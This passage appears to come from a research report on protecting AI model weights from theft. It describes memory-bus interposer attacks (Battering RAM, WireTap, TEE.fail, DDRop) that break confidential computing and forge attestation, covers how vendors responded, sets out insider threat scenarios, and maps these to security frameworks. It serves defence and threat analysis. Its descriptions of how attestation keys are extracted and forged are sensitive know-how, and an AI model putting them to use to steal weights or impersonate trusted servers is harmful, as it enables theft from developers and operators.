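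The System of Trust's questions about ownership and the age of a company would have revealed more. A search for the Hong Kong distributor would have found no such company, and one connected business in Taipei registered only in 2024. The low price was another warning sign, similar to the one MITRE gives about suspiciously cheap repair firms. But Mossad had prepared for such research, and a buyer who only searched the web would have found adverts, shops and apparently satisfied users. To uncover the deception, the buyer would have had to check sources that the seller could not write, such as official company registers, or ask to meet earlier customers. An AI company could make the same checks in a few days if an unfamiliar broker offered it scarce accelerators.

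## Physical attacks on a running AI server

A server that arrives unaltered can still be open to attack by anyone with physical access to it in the data centre. Confidential computing, a set of features in modern processors, is the processor makers' main protection for data on a machine that someone else runs. In 2025, researchers defeated it in three studies by placing cheap devices on the memory bus, the wiring between a processor and its main memory.

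### What confidential computing protects

Encryption protects stored files and network messages, but a processor has to decrypt data before it can compute with it. Someone who controls the server's operating system could copy the data at that point. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how confidential computing prevents this. The processor encrypts a program's memory with keys that the operating system never holds, and isolates the program so that other software can't read or alter it. It also signs an attestation, a record of the software it has loaded, which a remote customer can check before sending secret data.

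Intel's SGX protects part of a program in this way. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Nvidia extends the protection to its GPUs and encrypts the traffic between them and the CPU.

The technology suits an AI developer that rents its servers. The developer can keep its weights encrypted and release the key only to a machine with a valid attestation, so the operator's staff can run the model but not copy it. This makes attestation a valuable target. The weights of a running model sit mostly in the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory, which a device on the main memory bus can't read. But an attacker who can forge an attestation doesn't need to read them there, because the developer will send the key to the attacker's machine.

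### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

All three studies used an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the deterministic memory encryption in server processors, which always produces the same encrypted text for the same data at the same address. An observer can therefore recognise a repeated value without being able to decrypt it. WireTap and TEE.fail exploit this directly. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the researchers built a dictionary that matches encrypted text to its contents.

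| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon, AMD with SEV-SNP | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon | Intel 5th-generation Xeon, AMD Zen 5 EPYC |
| Memory | DDR4, the older standard | DDR4 | DDR5, the current standard |
| Cost of the equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the researchers obtained | Secrets from protected memory | An SGX attestation key | Intel attestation keys, forged SGX and TDX reports, signing keys from a protected AMD machine |
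| Effect on Nvidia's attestation | None reported | None reported | Unprotected programs passed it |

Battering RAM, a device KU Leuven developed with the University of Birmingham, makes two addresses point to the same place in memory, so an attacker can use one address to access data stored under the other. *TEE Anchor* calls this aliasing. Processors can check for aliases at start-up, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that a cheap DDR4 interposer evaded such a check.

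WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Its interposer is passive, and SecurityWeek reported that the parts were readily available second-hand. Extracting the key took no more than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

Much of the same team then attacked newer servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date, so its owner could not have prevented the attack by patching. They needed to watch the machine sign only one report. With the key, they could sign reports for any computer, including one with no protection. They also showed that such attacks do not need a costly laboratory, contrary to a common reassurance. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) had put the cost of the equipment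 at around $170,000, at least 170 times what they spent.

The most important result for AI concerns Nvidia. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine attestation from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, along with a forged Intel report. Two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one a front end for a language model, then passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any protection. The researchers did not have to break into the GPU or steal its key.

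None of the three studies reports copying a leading model's weights. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted weights from patterns in encrypted data, which suggests direct theft is possible in some settings. Forged attestation is the greater danger to a large model because the attacker receives the whole weights file and doesn't have to reconstruct it.

### How Intel, AMD and Nvidia responded

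Intel responded that TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement that physical attacks of this type are outside its threat model, which is a maker's account of the attacks its product should resist. It listed 4th-generation Xeon, 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as the DDR5 platforms concerned. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks of this kind, and Intel's exclusion would apply anyway to a GPU paired with an Intel processor.

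The makers have a practical reason for their position. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption with a microcode update, the usual way to repair a processor already in use. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks because its encryption varied with every write. But it covered only 512 megabytes, too little to hold the weights of a leading model, and Intel gave up the varying encryption on servers to cover a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* adds that Intel discontinued the consumer version partly for performance reasons, and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

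AMD sells physical protection for other products, including the tamper-resistant Versal chips it announced in November 2026 (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*). These chips are separate from the EPYC processors that Chuang and colleagues attacked, so they do not protect an AI developer who rents EPYC servers.

### Attacks and defences in 2026

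In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues extended the attacks in *DDRop*. They built a device from $159 of parts that makes DDR5 memory discard an update, so the processor keeps reading old data as if it were new. The processor can confirm that the data is encrypted but not that it is current. DDRop works against TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX. Earlier DDR5 devices had to slow the memory down (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). DDRop runs at the memory's full speed, so an operator who relied on noticing a slow server would miss it.

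De Meulemeester and colleagues switched a victim's virtual machine on TDX into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and restored the original data. The virtual machine kept running, and its attestation did not change. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of success, so five independent attempts would have about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. They also got a virtual machine containing a backdoor to pass attestation as a trusted one, without stealing a key. Intel's stricter memory-integrity mode would prevent the debug attack but not the forged attestation.

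Other attacks of 2026 needed no physical access, so restricting access to the racks does not prevent them. *Mior* (2026) describes a way for the operator's software to read and alter virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP, or to forge their attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys.

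Attestation can also mislead a customer even when it is genuine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could relay a genuine server's attestation and divert the customer's connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp was among the products affected.

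Because there is no fix for the processors in use, defenders have begun restricting which machines they trust. According to Chuang and colleagues, some blockchain services that rely on confidential computing are adding checks that a server is in a secure data centre. A stricter version accepts only specific processors that the customer knows are in safe places. An AI developer could do the same by recording the identity of each processor it rents and releasing the model weights only to those processors. This would stop an attacker who had stolen a key from an unrelated server, but not one who had tapped a server on the list.

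### Who has the access that the makers exclude

The makers' exclusion is reasonable for a company that runs confidential computing on its own machines in a guarded building. Chuang and colleagues note that server versions of the technology are designed for data centres and leave physical security to the operator. But a developer that rents servers wants protection from the operator too. De Meulemeester and colleagues raise the same objection, because confidential computing is supposed to keep data private even from the cloud provider. They list data-centre insiders, supply-chain tampering and legal compulsion as ways an attacker could get access.

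Touching the server is not enough. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes an account of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that also requires control of the operating system's kernel, its core. DDRop likewise assumes an attacker who controls the server's software. The people in the chain of custody therefore pose different degrees of risk:

- A system administrator with access to the racks may have everything the attack needs.
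- A repair technician can fit the device but needs a login, an accomplice or a separate intrusion to use it.
- A freight handler or an integrator can add an interposer, or swap in an altered memory module, long before the server holds any weights. Someone must still take control of its software later.
- A government can order the operator to provide both kinds of access.

An attacker can also work outside the victim's data centre. A stolen Intel key can sign reports for any computer, so the attacker could buy an ordinary server, extract its key in private and pose as a confidential cloud provider. The attack would still require the developer to choose that provider, or the attacker to divert a connection meant for another provider. Well-known cloud companies are harder to impersonate, so the risk is greatest for a developer that rents scarce accelerators from small firms it hardly knows.

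Schemes built on confidential computing make the same exclusion. *PAL\*M* (2026), a method for attesting the properties of large AI models, treats Nvidia's H100 hardware as trusted and does not cover interposers or swapped GPUs. A customer could therefore receive a proof about a model but have no protection against a technician who uses either attack while servicing the machine.

### What a kill chain would register

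Defenders using a kill chain would usually have nothing to record until the attacker used the stolen key. An attacker who extracts the key from their own server doesn't intrude on anyone else's network. An interposer in a rented server doesn't need to send data over the network either, and the developer renting the server sees a valid attestation throughout.

The exception is an attacker who fits the interposer but has to hack into the operator's systems to control the kernel. The hack is an ordinary intrusion, with exploitation and installation stages that the operator's security team could detect. Stopping the intruder at either stage would prevent the theft, even with the interposer already in place. An administrator authorised to change the kernel would leave the team far less to detect.

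Use of the key is also hard to spot. The developer releases its weights over an approved connection to what looks like an approved machine, so the transfer resembles a normal deployment. A limit on outgoing data might not stop the transfer, because the developer has to allow deployments. A better safeguard is to compare every release of a key with the list of servers the developer is renting. If the developer rents 30 servers, a release to a thirty-first would be a clear warning, but it would come too late unless the system made the comparison before sending the key.

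### Five questions about a tapped server

Suppose a contractor's technician who is allowed to replace memory installs an interposer in a rented AI server. An accomplice who works as an administrator for the operator then uses the interposer to steal an attestation key.

| Framework | Does it name the act? | Where in the chain of custody? | What does the attacker need? | Which loss? | What can the defender check? |
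|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill chain | No | Not covered | Not covered | Theft or damage, in the last stage | Intrusions into the operator's systems |
| ATT&CK | Partly: Hardware Additions | On site | Not covered | Covered under other tactics | Unknown devices, mainly on the network |
| CAPEC | Yes, across several patterns | Sustainment | A way past access controls | Not stolen keys or weights | Little that is specific |
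| SP 800-161 | Partly: wiretaps, in building searches | Operation and maintenance | Left to the user | Left to the user | Permissions (PE-2), tools (MA-3), inspection after repairs (SR-10) |
| System of Trust | Partly: unauthorised access to hardware | The data-centre operator | Not covered | Not covered | Entry logs |
| RAND's lists | Partly: direct physical access | The data centre | Staff, time and money | Theft of weights or insights | Rack sensors, searches for devices |

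In CAPEC, Physically Hacking Hardware is the closest pattern because it covers changes to installed equipment. Interception fits the listening devices used in WireTap and TEE.fail. Bypassing Physical Security would apply to a burglar but not to this technician, who has a valid badge. None of the three patterns describes how a device on the memory bus can be used to forge an attestation, so a defender who found the right entry could still not realise that the weights were at risk.

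NIST's controls are more useful to the operator. Under PE-2, the operator could authorise a technician to replace memory in one rack only. The operator might find the interposer by inspecting the technician's tools and parts on arrival (MA-3) or the memory slots after the repair (SR-10). An altered memory module would be harder to recognise than an extra board, so the operator should supply the replacement memory from its own stock. Fitting an interposer also normally requires switching the server off, so the operator should check that every shutdown and every opened case matches a repair order.

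A developer that rents servers can't carry out these checks itself, so it has to require them in the contract. NIST SP 800-161 doesn't mark its control on maintenance personnel (MA-5) as one that passes down to subcontractors, so the contract should explicitly cover the repair firm's staff.

A developer relying on the System of Trust's questions about physical access would not catch this technician, because the visit would be logged as a routine memory replacement. The developer could add questions about whether anyone may open a server alone and whether the people who service the hardware can also log in to it. If no one had both physical and login access, the technician would need an accomplice.

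RAND's 2024 judgement that probably only large organisations could break into protected hardware needs revising for confidential computing. Chuang and colleagues designed their attack for hobbyists with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and it did not require drilling into or freezing a chip. An operator should now expect a much wider range of people, including its own contractors, to be able to carry out the physical part of this attack.
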